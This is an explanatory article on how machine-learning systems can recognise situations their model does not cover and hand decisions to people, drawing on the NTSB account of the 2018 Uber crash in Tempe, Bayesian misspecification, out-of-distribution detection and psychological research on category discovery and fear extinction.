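# How an AI system can recognize situations outside its model and defer to people

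## What it means for a situation to fall outside a model

A machine-learning system acts on a model of its surroundings, made up of the categories, causes or habits it acquired in training. A situation falls outside the model when none of these describes it. Research on how a system could notice this, and when it should then turn to a person, draws on statistics, machine learning and the psychology of how people form categories. Statisticians have long worked with lists of hypotheses that may not include the true one. The problem became a matter of public safety once software began to drive cars and carry out other tasks with little supervision.

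### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Experimental driving software controlled the car, and one human operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

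The sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It first classified her as a vehicle, switched several times between vehicle and "other", then changed to bicycle, to "other", and back to bicycle, without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. The software used the class to predict where an object would go. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as standing still. Each change of class also removed the object's earlier positions from the prediction, so the software kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

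Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of an object it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and the company's training course prepared operators for them. The event was therefore missing from the model even though it was common.

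The crash also shows that a class for unknown objects does little good by itself. The software had one, but it assumed that any object in that class would stay still. After the crash, the company added mid-block crossing as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In the company's simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Adding the goal fixes one omission, but keeping the positions should help more widely because an object of unknown kind still has a speed and a direction.

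The NTSB found causes of the crash beyond the software. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a cell phone, and listed the company's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

### Confidence among wrong hypotheses

The Uber software switched between wrong answers, but a model can also become confident in a single wrong answer. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of data, shows how. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting, or prior, probability by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses on the list. The resulting posterior probabilities therefore always add up to one, even if every hypothesis fits the data badly.

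Take two hypotheses with equal priors. Suppose that a hypothesis that fits would give data of this kind a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The first hypothesis gives the data 10⁻⁶ and the second gives them 10⁻⁹. The posterior of the first is

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999.

It fits a hundred times worse than it should and still ends at 99.9%, because its only rival fits worse yet. Now put "something else" on the list, with a prior of 1%, and let it give the data a probability of 10⁻⁴:

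| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the data | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.495 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 33% |
| Second | 0.495 | 10⁻⁹ | 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03% |
| Something else | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 67% |

The probability of the favored hypothesis has dropped from near-certainty to one in three, although the data have not changed. The 10⁻⁴ is the weak point in this calculation because "something else" is too vague to imply a probability for the data, so somebody has to choose one. With 10⁻⁵ instead, the posterior probability of "something else" is only 17%.

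The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a fuller case in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995). One in six widgets from each of ten machines is defective, as is one in three from an eleventh. An inspector draws fifty widgets from a box of unknown origin, and all are bad. If the only two hypotheses are that the box came from one of the ten machines or from the eleventh, the probability that it came from the eleventh is within one part in 10¹⁴ of certainty, which no sensible inspector would believe. Jaynes then adds a third hypothesis, that a machine has broken down and 99% of its widgets are defective, with a prior probability of one in a million. Over the first seven bad widgets, the odds that the box came from the eleventh machine rise to about 10 to 1, but then they fall, and after eleven bad widgets a breakdown is more likely than not.

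This remedy works for the surprise its designer had in mind. The finished book, *Probability Theory*, shows in its section on *Multiple hypothesis testing* that the breakdown hypothesis becomes the most probable in the long run only if more than about 79% of the widgets are bad. If the true rate is 60%, none of the three hypotheses is right, yet the posterior moves toward certainty that the rate is one in three. Some models instead use a prior that always gives some probability to a new category, so their designers don't have to name the alternative in advance.

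### Misspecification

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the hypotheses it can represent is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, formally defines a model as a family of probability distributions p(y; θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is correctly specified if some value θ* gives the distribution the data come from, and misspecified if no value does.

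More data will not generally fix a misspecified model. Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the example of a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve. The line may fit thousands of points closely, but another stretch would have produced a different line, and neither line predicts well far from its own stretch. This problem is separate from overfitting, in which a model picks up noise because it has too few data. When a model is misspecified, as Jewson explains, more data typically drives the posterior toward the θ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the true distribution g of log g(y) − log p(y; θ). This θ gives the least wrong member of the family, but the posterior narrows around it as if it were the truth, so the implied margins of error are no longer reliable.

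Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrated the effect with a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60%. Both are wrong by the same amount, so a reasonable observer would hope to stay near fifty-fifty. But the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow with more tosses. With 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result, the odds for the 60% hypothesis are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. After 1,000 tosses the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. If one hypothesis is slightly less wrong, the data eventually favor it, but this can take many tosses. With hypotheses of 42% and 60%, the 60% hypothesis is worse, yet it gets a posterior above 99% in about 15% of data sets of 1,000 tosses.

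Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often obtain probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees that contradict one another. Oelrich and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

The posterior does not reveal the misfit, but comparing the data with what each hypothesis would normally produce does. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 1,000 tosses would give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15. The observed 510 is almost six standard deviations below that, and seven above the 400 expected under the 40% hypothesis, which shows that both hypotheses are false. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue for checks of this sort, which are separate from Bayesian updating. The checks have to compare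 the data with typical data, because a low probability alone is not sufficient evidence of misfit. Even under the correct hypothesis, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

A learner cannot always correct a wrong model by trying others, because the training data may not show which one is right. Commenting on Steinhardt's post, RogerDearnaley objected that a strong learner would not stay with a straight line but would move on to a quadratic. That seems right for curves, provided that the learner can represent the right curve and has data that distinguish it from the other candidates. But Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or indifferent, and all three possibilities are consistent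 with the robot's training. A larger model of the same data would not settle the matter, so someone has to tell the robot which is true.

### Shift, ignorance and chance

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual kinds. In covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given a cartoon cat. In semantic shift, the input is a new kind of thing, such as an airplane given to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog", so none of the available labels is correct. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source or process than the training data.

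Shift and misspecification often occur together, but either can occur alone. The fair coin never changed, yet both hypotheses about it were wrong from the first toss. Conversely, a model that contains the correct physical law may still predict well at temperatures absent from its training data.

Uncertainty can come from ignorance or from chance. More information would reduce the first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, but no available information would reduce the second, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, one coin might be known to be fair, while another has an unknown bias that could favor either side. A careful forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss of each, but a hundred practice tosses would improve the forecast only for the second coin. A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. The difference matters to a system that could ask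 a question, because an answer can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, under the conditions in which it was measured, so distribution shift can destroy it even if the system doesn't change.

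Researchers who want to detect OOD inputs usually compute an OOD score, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, and compare it with a threshold. They commonly evaluate the score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a threshold catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, the system raises 90 correct alarms and almost 5,000 false ones, so a person who had to respond to them all would soon have reason to ignore them.

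### Three separate questions

People discussing when a system should defer to a person tend to conflate three questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the system's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether a person would do better. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Likely wrong? | Would a person do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon cat that a photo classifier labels correctly | Yes | No | No |
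| An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A common type of X-ray that the system often misreads | No | Yes | Yes, if the person is a radiologist |
| The next toss of a fair coin | No | Half the time | No |

Li and colleagues argue that many detection methods measure one of these things and report it as another. A method based on a classifier's uncertainty measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. That uncertainty can be high for an ambiguous but familiar picture and low for the airplane, if the airplane shares the features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

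The value of a request for help depends on whether the person receiving it has the knowledge, attention and time to do better than the system. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

### Asking, deferring and abstaining

A system that has doubts can ask, defer or abstain instead of simply carrying on. Asking means requesting information from a person while keeping control of the task. The coffee robot might ask whether the vase matters, then finish making the coffee. Deferring means handing the decision to someone else, as when the robot stops and lets its owner clear the counter. Escalating means bringing the matter to a person in either of these ways. Abstaining means giving no answer, taking no action, or following a fallback that is known to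 be safe. The robot could abstain by leaving the counter alone. Taking no action is not safe for a car moving at 40 miles an hour, so abstaining there has to mean something like a controlled stop.

Uber's design shows how these can go wrong together. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it withheld the braking for one second. The company wanted to avoid violent maneuvers after false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. In effect the software deferred to the operator, but it gave no alert when the pause began. It sounded the alert when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, and planned to slow the car gradually.

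## How people decide that something belongs to no known category

People often recognize at a glance that an animal or a tool belongs to a kind they have never seen before. Psychologists explain this with models in which the list of categories can grow, whereas in the coin and widget examples somebody had to add the missing hypothesis by hand. These models always assign some probability to an unseen category, and much of the research concerns how large that probability should be and what should change it.

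### Anderson's rational model

In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson proposed the rational model of categorization, which starts from the best possible way to sort items into categories and treats human behavior as an approximation to it. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) explains that the learner in this model sorts items into clusters of similar things, and that one named category can contain several clusters. *SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2004) gives the example of spoons, which tend to be either large and wooden or small and made of steel, so an average spoon would be a poor guide to either kind. Anderson's model treats the category name as another feature of an item, which the learner can predict from the item's cluster.

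When an item arrives, it joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. Each option has a prior weight, which the learner multiplies by the probability that the option gives to the item's features. An existing cluster's weight is the number of items already in it, and a new cluster's weight is a fixed number, the concentration parameter α. If the learner has seen N items, of which n are in a given cluster, the prior probabilities are

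P(that cluster) = n / (N + α)

P(new cluster) = α / (N + α)

Anderson wrote this in terms of a coupling probability c, the chance that any two items belong together. An existing cluster then has the prior probability cn / ((1 − c) + cN), and dividing top and bottom by c gives the formula above, with α = (1 − c)/c. Anderson had independently arrived at the Chinese restaurant process, a prior that statisticians already used. It is named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty one. Researchers have since applied the same prior to animal conditioning and machine learning, sometimes giving recent items extra weight.

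Under this prior, a new item is more likely to join a larger cluster, and new clusters become rarer as items accumulate but never impossible. With α = 1, a learner should expect about five clusters among the first 100 items and between seven and eight among the first 1,000. With α = 10, it should expect about 24 among the first 100. Anderson often set c to 0.3, which makes α about 2.3, so a new category has slightly more prior weight than an existing one with two members.

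### A worked example

Suppose that a learner has seen eleven items that vary along one dimension. Cluster A has eight items around 0, and cluster B has three around 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Let α be 1. The learner also has to say what a new cluster would look like. Suppose it expects the center of a new cluster to lie around 2.5, with a standard deviation of 5, and the items to scatter around that center with a standard deviation of 1. Together these give a standard deviation of √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. Now an item appears at 2.5, halfway between the two clusters:

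| Option | Prior weight | Probability density at 2.5 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 8 | 0.0175 | 0.140 | 52% |
| Cluster B | 3 | 0.0175 | 0.053 | 19% |
| New cluster | 1 | 0.0782 | 0.078 | 29% |

The new cluster fits this item more than four times as well as either old one, but A's size outweighs the better fit. An item at 9 lies four standard deviations from B and nine from A, so the probability that it belongs to a new cluster is about 99%.

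Changing α has very different effects on different items. The table shows the probability of a new cluster:

| Position of the item | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 4% | 29% | 80% |
| 7 | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The item at 9 looks new under any of these settings. Whether the items at 2.5 and 7 look new depends mostly on α. A drawback of a high α is that it gives even an item in the exact middle of the largest cluster an 18% chance of being new.

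The spread assumed for a new cluster matters as much as α. If the learner thought a new cluster could be almost anywhere, with a standard deviation of 50, the item at 2.5 would have only a 4% probability of being new, the same as after a tenfold cut in α. This is because a wide distribution gives little probability to any particular item. The "something else" hypothesis had the same weakness, and a prior that allows for new categories does not remove it.

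### Why shortcuts make order matter

The example assumed that clusters A and B were already known. A real learner has to work out those clusters too, and to get an exact answer it would have to consider every way of grouping the items. Three items can be grouped in five ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about 52 trillion.

Anderson's shortcut was to put each item into its most probable cluster as it arrives and never reconsider. The item at 2.5 would always go into A, and the learner would from then on ignore the 29% chance that it belonged to a new cluster.

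Sanborn and colleagues replaced Anderson's shortcut with a particle filter, a method that statisticians use to track changing quantities. The learner keeps several complete groupings, called particles, at once. For each new item, it lists the ways of adding the item to each grouping, calculates the probability of each result, and draws the next set of groupings at random in proportion to those probabilities, so groupings that fit badly tend to disappear. With 100 particles, about 29 would open a new cluster for the item at 2.5, and with more particles the result approaches the exact answer. A filter with one particle holds a single grouping, as Anderson's shortcut does, but chooses it at random and would open the new cluster in 29% of runs.

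Under the exact model, the order of the items makes no difference. With α = 1, for example, the prior probability that the first two items belong together and the third stands alone is 1/2 × 1/3, the same as the probability that the first and third belong together and the second stands alone. But order does affect how people group items. Anderson and Matessa showed 40 people sixteen items, each with four two-valued features. For half the people, the first eight items emphasized the first two features, and for the other half they emphasized the last two. Everyone then saw all sixteen items on a sheet and divided them into two groups of eight. Of the 40 people, 25 (62.5%) split the items by a feature that their order had emphasized.

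Anderson's shortcut predicts that everyone would show the effect. In simulations by Sanborn and colleagues, the single-particle filter showed it in 63% of runs and a filter with 100 particles in 52%. The human figure's close match with 63% is partly luck, because its standard error is almost eight points. The experiment is strong evidence against Anderson's shortcut but hardly distinguishes one particle from 100. The filter with 100 particles also produced an effect of about the right size when the random draws favored the more probable groupings.

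Experiments by Smith and Minda bear more directly on how a learner opens a new cluster. Each of two categories contained an outlier that looked more like a member of the other category. People misclassified the outliers at first and learned them gradually, each person at a different point in the training. Anderson's shortcut does not reproduce this, because once an outlier has been assigned to a cluster, that cluster becomes a better match the next time the outlier appears. In samples of 100 simulated runs, the first assignment predicted all the later ones. The single-particle filter gives the outlier some chance of starting its own cluster on every round. Once that cluster exists, it fits the outlier so well that later copies usually join it. Sanborn and colleagues compared the two methods under 80 combinations of settings, and the filter fit the human data better in all of them.

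A learner that always picks the best available category can therefore keep missing a new one, however often it sees the same example. Choosing randomly gives it more chances to find the new category. But people may have learned the outliers differently. Nosofsky and Zaki explained the same data by proposing that people attend to a single feature at first and to all the features later.

The particle filter has no such advantage on older experiments that don't depend on order. Medin and Schaffer had people learn six training items and then judge new ones, to test whether resemblance to particular examples matters as well as resemblance to the average. Anderson's shortcut correlated with the human ratings at 0.95, and the single-particle filter at 0.90.

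### SUSTAIN and surprise

SUSTAIN, a model by Love and colleagues, starts with a single cluster centered on the first item and adds others only after a surprise, without calculating the probability that one is needed. Suppose it has one cluster of small birds and another of four-legged mammals. It predicts that a bat is a bird, because a bat is small and has wings. When a teacher says that the bat is a mammal, SUSTAIN creates a cluster centered on the bat, and it classifies the next bat correctly.

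Without a teacher, a poor match counts as the surprise. SUSTAIN calculates how strongly each cluster responds to the item:

activation = Σ λᵢʳ e^(−λᵢμᵢ) / Σ λᵢʳ

Here μᵢ is the distance between the item and the cluster on feature i, from 0 for a match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The attention to that feature, λᵢ, starts at 1 and rises if items keep matching their clusters on it. The exponent r controls how much the most attended features dominate. If the highest cluster activation is below a threshold, which Love and colleagues set at 0.5, the model creates a new cluster for the item. Otherwise, it adds the item to the most active cluster and moves that cluster's center slightly toward the item.

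Suppose items have four features and a cluster has one member. At first, a matching feature contributes 1 and a mismatch contributes e⁻¹, or about 0.37. An item that matches on one feature averages 0.53 and joins the cluster, while an item that matches on none averages 0.37 and starts a new one. If attention to every feature later rises to 3, a mismatch contributes only 0.05, and an item needs two matches to join. The learner therefore starts new clusters more readily as it discovers which features are reliable, even though the threshold stays the same.

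Love and colleagues tested SUSTAIN on six classic problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins devised in 1961. Eight figures differ in shape, size and color, and people learn to divide them into two categories of four. The easiest problem depends on a single feature, and the hardest requires people to memorize every figure. SUSTAIN usually solves the easiest with two clusters and the next with four. It needs six for each of the next three and eight for the hardest, so the number of clusters rises with how hard people find the problem.

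Sanborn and colleagues found a defect in Anderson's shortcut when they tested it on the same problems. Two clusters can be so close in probability that the precision of the computer's arithmetic determines which one the shortcut picks. When they reran the shortcut with settings from an earlier study, its squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.32. Random choice avoids this defect because two almost equally probable clusters have almost equal chances of being chosen.

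SUSTAIN needs less calculation than a full Bayesian model, but its rule for learning with a teacher has a drawback when a system must notice novelty before it acts. As Navarro and Kemp (2017) point out in *None of the above*, SUSTAIN creates a new cluster only after feedback, so until then it cannot reject all the known labels and has to call the bat a bird.

### Learning how often new categories appear

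Under Anderson's prior with a fixed α, the probability of a new category depends only on how many items the learner has seen, a prediction that is easy to test. After four items with α = 1, the probability is 20%, whether three of them belonged to one category or all four belonged to different ones. As the learner sees more items, it expects a new category less and less, even if every item so far has belonged to a new one.

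Navarro and Kemp asked 200 online workers to imagine insect traps. Each trap had caught up to six insects, labeled only with species codes, and participants judged the probability that the next insect would be a new species. The analysis used the 158 people whose answers followed a common pattern, although including the others made almost no difference. Another insect of a known species lowered the judged probability by 9.2 points on average, and an insect of a new species raised it by 7.5. The Chinese restaurant process with a fixed α wrongly predicts that an insect of a new species lowers the probability. Its squared error was 1.14 at the best setting, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for five alternative models.

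Some of the alternatives let the learner infer α from experience. For example, suppose the learner considers only two values, 0.5 and 5, and at first finds them equally plausible. If four insects belong to four different species, the probability that α is 5 rises to 97.5%, and the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is 54%. If three of the four belong to one species, 0.5 becomes the more probable value, and the chance of a new species is only 24%.

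Other models subtract a discount, d, between 0 and 1, from the weight of each known category. After N items in K categories, the probability that the next item belongs to a new category is (α + Kd) / (N + α). For a given N, this probability rises with the number of categories already seen. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the next insect has a 60% chance of being a new species if the first four belonged to four species, and a 40% chance if they belonged to two.

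A second experiment tested these ideas separately. Each trap now held twelve insects, and two traps could have the same number of species in different proportions. People thought a new species was slightly more likely when one species dominated, perhaps because a lopsided catch suggests that other rare species remain uncaught. Moving one insect from a common species to a rarer one lowered the judged probability of a new species by 0.9 points. Only the two models in which the learner infers the discount from experience predict this effect.

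These two experiments showed people only labels. In the third, 399 people learned made-up words for objects that varied along one dimension, then decided whether a final object belonged to a known category. They called it new 47% of the time when it was fairly close to the nearest category and 71% of the time when it was farther away. They were also less willing to call it new when a distant category had more members, although hardly anyone thought it belonged to that category. A fixed α cannot explain this effect. People were in effect choosing between "new" and the nearest category, which always had one member, so the prior odds of "new" stayed at α to 1. A learner who infers α can explain it, because repeated examples of any category suggest that new categories are rare.

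The design left some doubt because adding objects also changed how similar the objects were to one another. So Navarro and Kemp ran a fourth experiment that hid the pictures of all but one training object but showed every label. The two main effects appeared again, although the effect of adding a new category was small.

### How much the fits show

The successful models are also more flexible, and critics of Bayesian psychology object that a researcher with enough freedom over priors can fit almost any data. Anderson's prior has one adjustable number, and the most general model in *None of the above* has four. When Navarro and Kemp varied all four between 0 and 10 in simulations, the model always predicted that familiar additions lower the probability of a new category, that new ones raise it and that a more even spread lowers it a little, so people could have behaved in ways it cannot match.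 The fourth experiment was a stricter check because the models kept the settings fitted to the third. The most general model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.58 for the model with a fixed α. But a model that ignored category sizes reached 0.90, so the direction of each effect is better evidence here than the overall correlation.

The simulations only partly answer the objection, because a researcher can also change the kind of prior. Navarro and Kemp note that people who expect a box to hold only a few kinds of chocolate may react to a new kind in the opposite way, since each discovery leaves fewer kinds to find. Their most general model never predicted this reaction in the simulations, but a prior over a limited number of categories could predict it. To test such an account fairly, researchers would have to establish what people expect before seeing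 how they respond.

Good fits to the older experiments are even weaker evidence for any one theory, because quite different theories fit them well. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents a theory that explains results from several classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model and a later extension of it.

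## When learners infer a new latent cause, and when they miss one

A rat that has learned to fear a tone can lose the fear and regain it later without further training. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue, such as a tone, precedes something that matters to it, such as a mild electric shock. The rat shows its fear by freezing. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without the shock, a procedure called extinction, the freezing gradually stops. But it often comes back after some weeks (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the rat returns to the place where it learned the fear (renewal).

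Simple error-correction learning does not predict this. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, the animal stores one number, w, for the strength of the association and revises it after every trial:

new w = w + η(r − w)

Here r is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not, and the learning rate η is the fraction of the error that the animal corrects. With η = 0.3, ten tones without a shock reduce an association of 1 to 0.03. The model stores no other record of the fear, so it predicts that the fear will not return.

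Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, propose that the animal explains the tones and shocks by inferring unobserved states of the world, called latent causes, and stores a separate association for each one. During extinction, when tones come without shocks, it infers a new cause. The old association survives under the old cause, so the fear returns when the animal infers that the old cause is active again.

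### How the model weighs old and new causes

The model uses the Chinese restaurant process, with recent trials counting for more. The prior weight of an existing cause is the sum of 1/(time elapsed) over all the trials assigned to it, and the weight of a new cause is α. In most simulations, Gershman and colleagues set α to 0.1 and treated a day as 20 units of time and a month as 200. Suppose that a rat has heard three tones with shocks, one unit apart. If another tone comes one unit later, the old cause has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, and a new cause has a prior probability of 5%. If the tone comes a day later instead, that probability is 41%, and after a month it is 87%.

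The learner combines prior and fit as in Anderson's model, but the observation here includes both the tone and the outcome. Suppose that training has taught the rat to expect the full shock under the old cause, and that a day later it hears the tone and no shock follows. The published settings give these values:

| Option | Prior weight | Density of the tone | Density of no shock | Product | Probability |
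|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cause | 0.143 | 0.348 | 0.181 | 0.0090 | 39% |
| New cause | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.631 | 0.0139 | 61% |

The old cause fits the tone better because it has produced tones before. The new cause fits the missing shock better because it starts with no association. Before the outcome, the rat can use only the prior and the tone, which together give the old cause a probability of 69%, so the rat still expects a shock and freezes. The learner can therefore detect this kind of novelty only after acting on its old expectation, as with SUSTAIN's bat.

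The model then revises the association under each cause with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, scaled by the probability of that cause. The old association changes by 0.3 × 0.39 × (0 − 1), or about −0.12, and falls to 0.88. The new cause predicted the outcome correctly, so its association stays at zero. Because the old cause now predicts a weaker shock, the missing shock is weaker evidence against it, and the model recalculates the probabilities. It alternates between these two steps up to three times, depending on the length of the pause before the next trial. In this example, the probability of the old cause rises from 39% to 46% and then to 52%. The model then assigns the trial to the most probable cause and, like Anderson's shortcut, does not revise that assignment later. The trial therefore goes to a new cause after one round but to the old one after three, although the rat has observed nothing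 more.

Gershman and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling result from the laboratories of Monfils and Schiller. A single reminder tone, ten minutes to an hour before extinction, made the fear less likely to return in both rats and people. In the simulations, the pause allows enough rounds for the model to assign the later tones to the old cause and weaken its association. Without the pause, or with a much longer one, the model assigns the tones to a new cause. Several other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect. The model can explain some of these failures, because an older memory or a very different box makes a new cause more probable. However, these explanations came after the results.

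The prior also explains why fear returns with time. Suppose a learner hears a tone followed by a shock, then a day later hears the tone without a shock. One time unit after the second trial, the prior gives that trial's cause 21 times the weight of the first trial's cause. A month later the ratio is only 1.1, so the tone makes the learner expect a shock again. The model implies that this recovery is never complete, but Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few experiments in which it seemed to be.

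### The two effects of a prediction error

A prediction error, the difference between the expected and the observed outcome, has two effects in this model. It changes the association under the old cause, and it is also evidence for a new cause, which protects the old association from change. In the next table, the rat expects shocks of different strengths under the old cause but never receives one. The rest of the example stays the same.

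| Expected shock (1 = the training shock) | Probability of the old cause | Drop in the old association after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.01 |

The old association changes most when the error is intermediate in size. A small error leaves little to correct, while a very large one leads the learner to infer a new cause and barely change the old association. The error size that produces the most change depends on α and on how much variation the learner expects in the outcome, since a learner used to erratic shocks will attribute a larger error to chance.

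Because the prior gives more weight to explanations with few causes, a learner will usually revise the old cause at first, but if large errors continue, the evidence for a new cause builds up.

### Making the shocks fade out

If large errors protect an old fear, a procedure that keeps the errors small should weaken it. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this idea on 47 rats in one experiment and 32 in another. Each rat first heard three 20-second tones, each ending with a half-second foot shock. The next day it heard 24 tones. The standard group received no shocks that day. The gradual group received a shock with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. The reverse group had the same gaps between shocks in the opposite order, with shocks at tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No group received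 a shock during the last nine tones.

The first experiment tested the rats again 30 days after extinction. In the second, they received two shocks without a tone on the day after extinction, and the test followed a day later. The table shows the average percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing, over the last four tones of extinction and the four tones of the test:

| Group | End of extinction, experiment 1 | After 30 days | End of extinction, experiment 2 | After reminder shocks |
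|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The second experiment gives the clearer result, with freezing at 32% in the gradual group, 54% in the standard group and 56% in the reverse group. But the standard group had finished extinction at 13%, half the gradual group's level, so its rise of 41 points partly reflects a low starting point. The difference among the three groups at the end of extinction fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.07). The reverse group is a better comparison because it started only three points below the gradual group and ended 24 points above it. The gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so some of its advantage may have been reduced fear of the box.

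The first experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Freezing in the standard group rose by only four points over the month, and the 95% confidence intervals of all three groups overlap at the test, although the differences among the groups were statistically significant. One day after extinction, the standard group had frozen less than the other two, so the gradual schedule looked worse at first and its benefit appeared only in the later test.

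The reverse group's results rule out the number of shocks as the explanation. They also expose a gap in the theory because, as Gershman and colleagues note, a successful model would have to represent how the frequency of shocks changes over time. Gradual change also doesn't always prevent the response from returning. When Kehoe and White weakened the shock in steps for rabbits, instead of making it rarer, the response still recovered between sessions. The rabbits may have felt one of those steps as an abrupt change, but nobody had tested that explanation.

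Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, apply this idea to exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face something they fear in safe conditions. Moderate surprises might slowly revise the old "dangerous" cause and bring lasting benefit. Large surprises might bring quick relief by creating a new "safe" cause, but leave the old one intact. Some therapists deliberately maximize surprise, and on this account they also need to make the safe cause apply widely, for example by having patients practice in many places. Because either route can reduce fear during treatment, the speed of improvement would not reliably predict relapse. Berwian and colleagues offer these ideas as hypotheses to test in trials, not as clinical advice.

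### Gradual and abrupt change in people

A similar experiment, reported in *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues, 2014), measured what people remembered. In it, 32 students saw sequences of 18 lines. Each line differed from the one before by 14.4 degrees in angle and 0.89 millimeters in length. In half of the sequences, one step in the middle was four times as large, but the total distance between the first and last lines was about the same as in the other half. The students predicted each line before they saw it, and at the end they reconstructed one of the first three from memory.

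The reconstructions were farther from the first line and closer to the last after a gradual sequence than after a sequence with a jump. Apparently, the later lines in the gradual sequence distorted the memory of the earlier ones, and the jump prevented this. A general tendency to remember recent lines better cannot explain the difference, because the last line was equally far from the first in both conditions.

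The model that Gershman and colleagues prefer assumes that the world drifts slowly within a "mode", their term for a latent cause, and occasionally jumps to another mode. For example, the temperature a person feels outdoors drifts over a day, but it changes at once when they walk into a building. Of the four models the researchers fitted, only this one reproduced the pattern in the reconstructions. But a model with a single drifting mode predicted the students' guesses about the next line just as well, so the evidence for separate modes comes only from the memory results. The experiment also didn't test whether people return to an old mode when its conditions come back, which is a central claim of latent-cause theories.

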